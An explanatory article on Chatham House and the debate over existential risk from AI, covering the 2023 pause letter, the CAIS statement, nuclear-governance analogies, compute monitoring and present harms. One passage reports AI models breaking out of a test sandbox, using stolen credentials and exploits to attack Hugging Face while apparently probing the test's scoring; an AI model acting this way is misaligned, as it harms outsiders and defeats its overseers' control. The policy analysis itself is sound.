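# Chatham House and the debate on existential risk from advanced AI

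## Chatham House and the 2023 warnings about AI

Chatham House is a London institute for international affairs. Since 2023 its staff, outside authors and guests have debated whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity or permanently wreck its future. The institute itself takes no side. The emphasis of the published work has shifted from doubt about the evidence towards preparation for an AI crisis.

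Two short articles show how differently Chatham House writers treated the risk in 2023 and 2026. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. In December 2026, Alex Krasodomski, who directs the institute's Digital Society Programme, urged Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure global guardrails against the loss of control over increasingly powerful AI (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski 2026). Three months earlier, in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) had argued that a warning from the AI company Anthropic deserved serious attention but should not be used as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

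### The institute and its formats

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, dates from 1920. It is a charity that carries out research and brings officials, executives and scholars together. Its *Annual review 2025/26* (2026) reports more than 300 private and public events over the year.

Several Chatham House programmes work on AI. The Digital Society Programme lists the governance of AI among its research areas, along with disinformation and the role of industry. It belongs to the Global Governance and Security Centre, launched in September 2025 (Chatham House, 2025), which also contains the programmes on international security, international law and global health. The security programme's agenda includes the effect of AI on nuclear stability. Five years before the public alarm of 2023, Cummings, Roff and Cukier (2018) called for better near-term management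 of AI in the Chatham House report *Disruption Anticipated*, to reduce longer-term risks and to keep the technology from reinforcing existing inequalities.

Chatham House approaches the debate about advanced AI as a question about power between states. Olivia O'Sullivan, the director of its UK in the World Programme, spoke there in October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She said that Chatham House is not a technological research centre, but "we see technology as fundamentally geopolitical", and that its staff follow developments that could reshape the global order. In her account, the United States leads in innovation, China is building its own advanced AI industry, the European Union is the largest regulator, and most other countries, including Britain, fit into none of these blocs. Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme* page also describes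 private companies as new centres of power. This approach leads to questions about which governments could agree on a limit, who could enforce it and which country or company would gain, whereas a computer scientist might first ask whether anyone can make a given system behave as intended.

Chatham House says in *Our mission and values* that it does "not take institutional positions on policy" and that the views of its experts and contributors are not formal positions of the institute. Its research papers carry a broader disclaimer that Chatham House "does not express opinions of its own". A news report that begins "Chatham House believes" is therefore almost always wrong, and the view should be attributed to the author. The institute also says that it prefers to invite people from different sides of an argument to its events, and that an invitation is not an endorsement.

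Chatham House also says that it keeps control of its research, whoever funds it. This matters for research on AI because AI companies have an interest in the rules it might inspire. The institute's *Responsible AI and Society* project, for instance, is a series of activities in cooperation with Google. The policy is a safeguard, but outsiders must rely mostly on the institute's own account of how well it works.

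Chatham House checks some formats more thoroughly than others. According to its *Our editorial standards*, every report and research paper goes through peer review inside and outside the institute, fact-checking and a test for originality. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) went through that process. Its authors interviewed crisis experts in 2025, thanked anonymous reviewers and published in March 2026. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a research paper on common assumptions in AI policy, appeared in April 2023, within weeks of the first of that year's public warnings. Because such checking takes time, the paper was almost certainly not a reply to that warning.

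Chatham House can publish an expert comment, its name for a short signed opinion article on its website, much faster than a report or research paper. Afina and Lewis published theirs four weeks after the warning they were answering. In-house editors hold comments to the institute's standards, but the institute promises external peer review only for reports and research papers. A comment is good evidence of what its authors thought at the time, but its factual claims need support from other sources.

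*The World Today*, the institute's quarterly magazine, is a forum for debate whose authors may have no affiliation with the institute, according to Chatham House's *Publications* page. Its autumn 2026 issue had AI on the cover, and the editors asked six experts about regulation, job losses and competition with the United States and China for Chatham House's *How AI could change the world* (2026). The survey shows a range of opinion and was not meant to settle these questions.

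A panel guest's remark has the least institutional weight, since no editor or reviewer sees it first. O'Sullivan's panel included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Katie O'Donovan, the director of public policy at Google UK. Each spoke for themselves. However, an unreviewed answer from Bengio on how AI systems learn may well be worth more than a reviewed paragraph by a specialist in diplomacy, because review doesn't measure how much someone knows.

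Chatham House normally holds its events on the record. Occasionally it applies the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. Some of what officials and company staff have said about AI at the institute therefore cannot be attributed to them.

### The pause letter and the CAIS statement

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 brought the idea of an AI catastrophe into ordinary politics. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), generally known as the pause letter and dated 22 March 2023. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that the American company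 OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause only on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. Because "more powerful than GPT-4" has no agreed unit, the FAQs suggest a threshold for the total computation used in a training run, which they say most researchers accept as a good proxy for a model's power.

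During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also proposed measures for governments, including new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic material, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

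The signatories' main reason was a race between laboratories to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda or take over all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. They also asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. They held that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and said that point had come.

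Critics objected that a pause would let other countries catch up. The organisers replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first point depends on the pause ending after six months, but the demand was for "at least" six months.

The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter shows 31,810 signatures. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, writing for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, put the number at over 50,000. The organisers' count is safer, and it fits the figure of more than 30,000 that Aguirre (2024) gave in *The Pause Letter* a year after the letter's publication. Early totals were unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never signed.

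Struckman and Kupiec questioned 37 of the experts who had signed the letter. Many had neither expected nor advocated a pause, and existential risk was not their main worry. They agreed that companies were deploying advanced AI too fast, and some hoped the letter would push regulators to act or give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Thirty-seven experts are too few to represent the more than 30,000 people who signed, but their answers show that the total is not a count of people who feared extinction.

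The second appeal, published on 30 May 2023, is one sentence long. The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk*, or CAIS statement, declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit for research and advocacy that issued the statement, said it was brief because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would make it common knowledge that a growing number of them shared that concern. The statement gives no argument for the risk. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, offered part of one, saying that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that governments should set up institutions for AI before a similar surprise.

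DailyAI (2023) reported 350 signatories at the launch, about a hundredth of the pause letter's eventual total. Their prominence mattered more than their number, as they included Bengio, fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

The pause letter asked AI laboratories to take a specific action, so anyone could check whether they had complied, and they had not. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead", although the letter had helped to make deep fears about AI respectable and regulators were hurrying to finish their rules. The CAIS statement ranks a risk but asks for no particular law, limit or delay, so an executive could sign it and then approve a larger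 training run without violating it.

A reader can accept all of the pause letter's claims about danger and still reject the pause as unenforceable. But rejecting the CAIS statement means disputing either the risk or whether it belongs alongside nuclear war as a priority, as Afina and Lewis did in June 2023.

### Extinction, catastrophe and ordinary harm

People often use the same alarming words to mean different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some insiders use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death or the collapse of vital systems, from which humanity could recover, however high the death toll.

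The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley Park meeting, defines *frontier AI* as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The models that qualify therefore change over time. GPT-4 did in 2023 but has long since ceased to. The paper concentrates on two of the dangers tied to such models, known as *frontier risks*. One is misuse, as when AI helps someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament's upper chamber, notes that experts have described theoretical routes to such a loss but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain.

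*Present harms* come from AI already in use. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, gave examples from policing, the justice system and job interviews, where AI systems have proved inaccurate and biased against women and people of colour. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, also lists discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power as harms, so it shares a concern about present harms with the letter's critics.

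A cyberattack on hospitals illustrates the difference between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a criminal group uses an AI model to find flaws in software that most of a country's hospitals share, and then to write ransomware, a program that locks computers until the victim pays. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that AI-generated ransomware is for sale on underground markets. In this scenario, doctors lose access to patient records and test results, ambulances have nowhere to take patients, and thousands of people die before engineers restore the systems. The attack would be catastrophic but not existential, because the rest of the population would survive, hospitals abroad would still work, and the country could rebuild its networks and change its laws. It would be existential only if it led to something that permanently destroyed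 the capacity to recover everywhere in the world.

Afina and Lewis made the same distinction when they wrote that over-dependence on AI in critical infrastructure could be a serious vulnerability but "would not be catastrophic for the species". They used "catastrophic for the species" to mean roughly what others call existential.

The hospital attack is also a case of misuse, since the criminals direct the model throughout. If the model kept attacking new hospitals after the criminals tried to shut it down, the event would also involve a loss of control, but recovery could still be possible. Wilkinson and colleagues list loss of control with financial collapse and the misuse of autonomous weapons as a crisis that might push governments into an agreement, which assumes that governments would survive it.

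## The nuclear comparison and the demand for evidence

Afina and Lewis wrote their expert comment of 28 June 2023 in response to the CAIS statement of the month before and a proposal from Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for an international AI agency. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Afina and Lewis made two independent claims: that there was no hard evidence that AI was an existential risk, and that nuclear-style inspection would not work for AI.

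They slightly overstated the first appeal, writing that industry leaders and scientists had claimed that AI is "as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war". The signatories had put the two dangers on the same list of priorities but had not said that they were equally large.

Afina and Lewis did not mention the pause letter. Searches by the letter's name, by Afina's name and in *The World Today* found no direct reply to it from Chatham House in 2023, but they did not cover every programme or member of staff, so one may exist. Afina referred to the CAIS statement in Chatham House's *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity* (2023), three weeks before the joint comment. In *From the editor*, the magazine's editor, Escobales (2023), introduced an autumn issue on AI by noting alarm "from all quarters, even from its creators". By contrast, *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*,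 from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists interviews the centre's researchers gave about the pause letter, including one in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why he had signed it.

### A known danger and a hypothetical one

Afina and Lewis wrote that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early in their development. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bombs could do, and by recent calculations, fewer than 100 of them would make the planet uninhabitable for people. For AI they saw "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk". They said many of the fears were hypothetical and drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They still wanted people to examine the larger risk step by step as evidence came in,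 but warned that moving too fast to control AI could also do harm.

The contrast with nuclear weapons is less sharp than it looks, because nobody has observed a nuclear war that ended humanity. The evidence from 1945 concerns two cities, and the claim that nuclear war could make the planet uninhabitable rests on calculation. The real difference is that physicists can start from the energy of a bomb and work out the blast, the fires and the smoke, while nobody has a comparable model of how a future AI system would behave.

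Nuclear weapons were also once hypothetical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret and alerted policymakers to the danger, with limited or ambiguous success. If he had waited for hard evidence that a bomb would work, he would have given his warning only after one had been built.

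### How much evidence a warning needs

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) develops the argument from an earlier paper he wrote with Matthew Connolly. It was aimed at the science journal *Nature*, whose editors had dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk, rather than at Chatham House.

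Price argues that when one mistake would be much worse than another, the burden of proof should fall on whoever risks the worse one. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be well as possible heart attack patients, because sending home someone who is really ill would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price places the burden on those who want to set the risk aside.

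Price uses the risk of flying on a commercial airline as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have some three serious accidents a year, so the risk is around one in ten million per flight. At those odds, a disaster that would kill eight billion people has an expected loss of 800 lives. But Price does not say whether the limit for AI applies to each new model, each year or the whole future of the technology, and these would be very different standards.

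Afina and Lewis do better on this test than the editors of *Nature*, because they wanted the study of existential risk to continue. But by stressing the lack of hard evidence, they put the burden of proof on people who warn of disaster, while Price would put it on people who reassure. Price's principle can help people decide when to take a danger seriously, but not what to do about it, so it does not support an AI version of the IAEA. It also gives no way to tell credible warnings from invented ones. For that, Price relies on listening to experts, while accepting that major figures in the field are on both sides.

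Hard evidence was also probably impossible to produce in 2023. At Chatham House that October, Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked whether AI's potential harm could be tracked. Yoshua Bengio replied that for much of it, including whether AI acts in line with human norms, "The answer is a big no." If nobody can measure a danger, failing to find it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. An untestable warning also gives a government little to act on. That same month, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) reported a complaint from sceptics that people warning of frontier risks had not explained how those risks would arise in practice.

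Part of such an explanation now exists. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the AI agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. So a model can defeat its developer's barriers and attack an outsider in pursuit of a narrow goal. This failure of containment is a concrete example of one step in the theoretical routes to loss of control. It does not show that people had permanently lost the ability to stop the models, let alone that such models could end humanity.

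At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, read from a letter by the government's AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI without human involvement.

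The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a shared scientific account. Bengio chairs its group of about 100 experts, and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) lists Britain, China and the United States among the countries represented on its advisory panel. As of 2025, the experts classed loss of control as a malfunction, along with unreliability and bias. Rival governments have therefore backed a scientific assessment that covers loss of control, though its inclusion does not mean that it is likely.

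By the end of 2026, the risk that a model might escape from a test and attack someone else's computers was no longer hypothetical, but the risk of extinction still was.

### Uranium, chips and copies

The argument about inspection does not depend on how large the risk is. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and tries to prevent its military use. Afina and Lewis explain that its inspectors visit power plants and research reactors in countries without nuclear weapons to check that no nuclear material has gone to a weapons programme. Inspectors can check this because a bomb requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces.

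A government that secretly moves plutonium from a research reactor to a weapons laboratory has to hide the missing material at the reactor and every trace at the laboratory, since even a tiny residue can expose the work. A government that cannot get such material cannot build a bomb, however good its scientists are.

In 2023 Afina and Lewis called the IAEA's record extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They added that the agency had helped to reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's. Inspectors can therefore expose a violation without being able to end it. The safeguards they describe apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. If AI safeguards likewise exempted the countries already ahead, they would not cover the United States or China.

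Afina and Lewis called AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons". It is mostly software, has countless ordinary uses, and is even harder to contain when released as open source. They granted that training a model can take heavy investment and very powerful supercomputers, but gave more weight to how widely people use the results.

Bengio also discussed the supercomputers at Chatham House four months later, although he was answering a question from the audience, not replying to Afina and Lewis. Lara Turner, a master's student, had asked about monitoring compute, the chips and computing capacity that AI needs. Bengio called this one of the most important rules that governments could introduce. He said that only about three companies in the world could make the necessary chips, that fewer than a handful could train the largest models, and that the next generation would cost around a billion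 dollars. He wanted governments to register the largest models and the computing capacity behind them, license their use, and withdraw the licence if a system proved unsafe. For example, officials might want to examine a sale of 20,000 graphics processing units, the chips used for training, before allowing it.

This would give inspectors something physical to count. Hatz reports that researchers have found two limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Also, once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, other people can copy the finished system. The nuclear field has no close equivalent, because a stolen bomb design is useless without the material to build it. Hatz also cites Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification. Baker concluded that verification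 might be manageable for AI if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

Afina and Lewis claim that AI is difficult or impossible to contain. The claim is too broad when applied to training the largest models, at least as Bengio described the industry in 2023, but it is much stronger for a model whose weights are already public. Bengio said that monitoring compute would address frontier risks, which he called only part of the picture. Such monitoring would not detect an unfair recruitment program running on an ordinary office server.

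### Drug approval and climate science as models

Afina and Lewis preferred to borrow from other fields. They thought a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) for approving medicines could oversee the release of AI products. A company would launch its product in stages, submit to audits and assess the product's direct and indirect effects. A model that advises doctors, for instance, might start in a few hospitals and spread to others only after auditors had checked the results. They also recommended studying the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food, and attempts to regulate gene editing and embryo research in very different cultures.

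An approval system of this kind does not need to find hidden AI, because a company that wants customers has to apply for approval. But the system could miss a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use or that a state builds in secret, and those are the cases where a government would most want inspectors.

Afina and Lewis took inspiration for an international AI agency from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The AI agency would gather evidence, assist negotiations and carry out long-term research. It could be new or part of an existing body such as the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules for radio. Bengio supported much of this at Chatham House. He wanted regulators with powers like the FDA's, able to react quickly to new dangers, and an IPCC-like organisation for the harms and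 risks of AI. He disagreed with Afina and Lewis mainly about whether hardware gives governments a way to control the technology.

Britain has since helped to build partial versions of both. The International AI Safety Report performs some of the functions of an IPCC. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares the AI Security Institute's tests of powerful models before release to drug trials. Carnegie also reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But the institute had that access because Anthropic allowed it, whereas the FDA has the power to keep a drug off the market.

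### What researchers use the comparison for

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons often want something other than a copy of the IAEA. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field for the governance of AI. Their subjects include the first attempts to control the atomic bomb, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Most of the works that analyse an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, for reasons similar to those of Afina and Lewis: inspectors would struggle to monitor software that spreads and changes quickly, private companies play a much larger part in AI, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

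Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Some strategists borrow concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under the latter, states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI because each could attack the infrastructure that the other's AI depends on.

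Other researchers look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN after the Second World War, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. The plan also shows that governments once seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb, which makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to raise.

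Hatz included only works that explicitly draw on the nuclear field for lessons about AI, so the sample probably leans towards authors who expected to find some. Even so, the review weakens the common objection that nuclear history is irrelevant because AI differs from uranium. That difference rules out copying the IAEA's methods, but not learning from nuclear history.

Jones (2025) wrote *From nuclear stability to AI safety* for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. Jones calls the case against transferring nuclear governance to AI compelling, because AI lacks state control and reliable verification, but still wants nuclear experts to help because they know how rival states manage escalation and build norms. Jones also suggests that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that promotes good practice in nuclear exports, has parallels for AI exports.

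### Cooper and the timing of an agreement

Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, returned to the nuclear comparison in *The World Today* on 6 July 2026. *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026) presented technological change as one of several threats gathering at once. According to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*, she warned that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade" and wanted the United States and China to take part in any agreement.

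Cooper wrote that governments agreed on nuclear rules only after Hiroshima and that they must not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima". In the passages quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*, she called for international consensus on safety and guardrails but did not propose nuclear-style inspectors.

Cooper's argument is about when governments should agree, while Afina and Lewis's argument about the IAEA concerns which methods would work. A government could accept both arguments and negotiate staged approval and a joint scientific panel before any disaster. Afina and Lewis also gave an account of the history similar to Cooper's, naming deep fear of nuclear war as a key motive for founding the IAEA.

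The two arguments differ on evidence. Afina and Lewis treated Hiroshima as the kind of proof that AI lacked, while Cooper argued that nobody should wait for such proof. In a *Guardian* interview quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Cooper described the dangers as hostile states, state-backed criminals and terrorists using technology against Britain. Cooper was not predicting extinction, and an attack on the scale of Hiroshima would be catastrophic but not existential.

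The history is more complicated than Cooper's version. Hiroshima alone did not produce an agreement, since the Baruch Plan failed and the IAEA opened twelve years later. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and thought limiting the spread of nuclear weapons served their own interests. That is a reason not to count on a disaster to bring governments together, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a crisis might, and also to doubt that governments will agree early. Cooper expected less from Washington, and The Next Web called getting the United States and China to agree on anything "the catch". In December Krasodomski likewise wrote that Britain would need both countries on board.

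## Frontier risks, present harms and corporate power

The British government confined its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023, to frontier risks. A week earlier, Chatham House's panel discussed whether that was right. Bengio and O'Donovan appeared with Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI serve people and society; Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor; and Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for data science and AI.

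### The panel before Bletchley Park

Bengio began with misuse, saying that AI systems might match the best programmers within a few years, which would help people attack computer networks, and that existing systems already made it easy to design toxic chemicals. He was also very worried about systemic risks, meaning damage to the financial system, the job market or democracy, for instance through fake videos of politicians. Many of these dangers, as well as the possibility of losing control of AI, arose because nobody knew how to build an AI system that reliably behaves as intended. Companies were racing to build more powerful ones anyway. Most of the dangers he listed fall far short of extinction. His warning about cyberattacks has held up well, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face less than three years later.

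Bennett accepted the case for studying frontier risks but thought the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". She said that algorithms already affected everyday life and that British regulators probably lacked the capacity to oversee them. She added that the government knew how to fix this and should get on with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute had urged the government to adopt a broad definition of AI safety, covering accidental harms such as self-driving car crashes and discrimination in sifting job applications.

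Christopher Townsend, an audience member, said that governments regulate aircraft so that they don't fall out of the sky, and asked what the big risk was with AI. Kleinman said that people should worry about more mundane harms "before the killer robots turn up", such as the possibility that they would have no way to challenge an AI system's wrong decision. She had just heard about a 14-year-old whose school believed that ChatGPT had written his essay, and who had to try to prove otherwise. She had also watched Microsoft's Copilot produce a presentation in 43 seconds, and wondered what people who make presentations for a living would do instead. Bengio agreed that such harms were very important, but said the big short-term risk was terrorists and other bad actors. Bennett doubted that any technology has one big risk, since even cars need separate rules for crashes, emissions and parking.

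Innes raised the opposite danger, that fear would stop people from using a helpful technology. During the pandemic, machine learning had helped hospitals see where demand was rising. She wanted governments to address all the risks and said the choice was "not either/or". She also had evidence that supported Kleinman. The Turing and Ada Lovelace institutes had surveyed about 4,000 people in Britain on what would help them to trust AI. They asked first for laws and regulations to make it safe, and second for a way to appeal to a person against an algorithm's decision.

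O'Donovan had more confidence in existing institutions. She said that regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees communications, were already looking at AI, and that electoral law requires publishers of campaign material to identify themselves, whether on a leaflet or online. Asked whether AI could kill democracy, she warned against thinking "only in existential terms". Innes replied that campaigners could now tailor messages to individuals and test them on vast numbers of people, and that the pace of change was extraordinary.

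All five welcomed the summit, and none dismissed either frontier risks or present harms. Bennett said she and Bengio would probably want many of the same outcomes, and that a better understanding of powerful models would help with both catastrophic and everyday risks. The panel's agreement partly reflects the choice of guests, since it included nobody who thought frontier risks were imaginary.

The most important disagreement was between Bennett and O'Donovan, over whether regulators could cope with AI. If they could, a summit on frontier risks alone would do little harm, because other officials were dealing with the rest, but otherwise it would take up the time of ministers who should have been strengthening the regulators. O'Donovan showed that regulators were interested in AI, but not that they had enough staff or expertise. Her employer also stood to gain if the government decided that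 existing rules were enough.

Chatham House published an expert comment on the summit on 26 October 2023. It mentioned the sceptics' complaint that frontier risks drew attention away from jobs and discrimination, but gave more space to the chance of getting companies and major powers to slow down and coordinate. Only a few rich countries and laboratories could build frontier AI, while the risks might affect everyone. One of the comment's tests for the summit was therefore whether it would give the Global South a voice. The comment also described an alternative to an "IAEA for AI", based on the body that checks countries' aviation rules against international standards. A few countries could adopt minimum standards for AI and then restrict AI trade with countries that refused to adopt them.

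Hopes for the summits later fell. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a Chatham House expert comment on that February's summit in New Delhi, said that smaller and regional gatherings were more likely to produce solutions.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the focus on extinction often combine the claims that present harms are more certain, that they matter more, and that attention to extinction crowds them out. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered combined them in its headline, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Present risks deserve discussion, but they are a reason to stop talking about doomsday only if people cannot discuss both.

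Few people dispute that present harms are more certain, because researchers have documented them. Whether they matter more depends on values as well as probabilities. Price's principle implies that even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a smaller harm that is certain. But someone who lost a job because of a faulty program has already been harmed, and may reasonably distrust a calculation based on a probability that nobody can measure. Kleinman's point was mainly about timing, since she agreed that the existential threat was "part of the story".

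The claim about crowding out, which Afina and Lewis also made in June 2023, is causal, so evidence can count for or against it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

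Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Politicians had not neglected current problems either. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The researchers accepted that some trade-offs were possible, though. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. They selected examples rather than counting laws systematically, and one of them, Uuk, works for the organisation behind the pause letter.

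The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online survey experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

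The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the last, although the latter increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

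One result from the May study did suggest distraction, as readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction and disappeared in the larger June study. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their article's title.

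Their experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a summit has limited hours, and a government that hires ten experts on biological weapons may not be able to hire ten on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers would need to follow budgets, staffing and parliamentary time over several years to settle the matter.

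Present harms can also lose attention when political fashion changes. Krasodomski chaired a Chatham House event called *Beyond the hype* on 2 October 2025 (Chatham House, 2025). The guests were Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, and Simon Biggs, a researcher at Anthropic. Tess Buckley of the trade association techUK asked from the audience about the move from "safety" to "security", as in the new name of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Goldfarb-Tarrant thought the reasons were mainly geopolitical, and that discrimination and misinformation had become less popular causes although neither problem had gone away. She also saw a benefit in the new label, which brought together people who feared future systems and people fighting cybercrime now. If she is right, some present harms lost attention while talk of hypothetical dangers was also losing ground.

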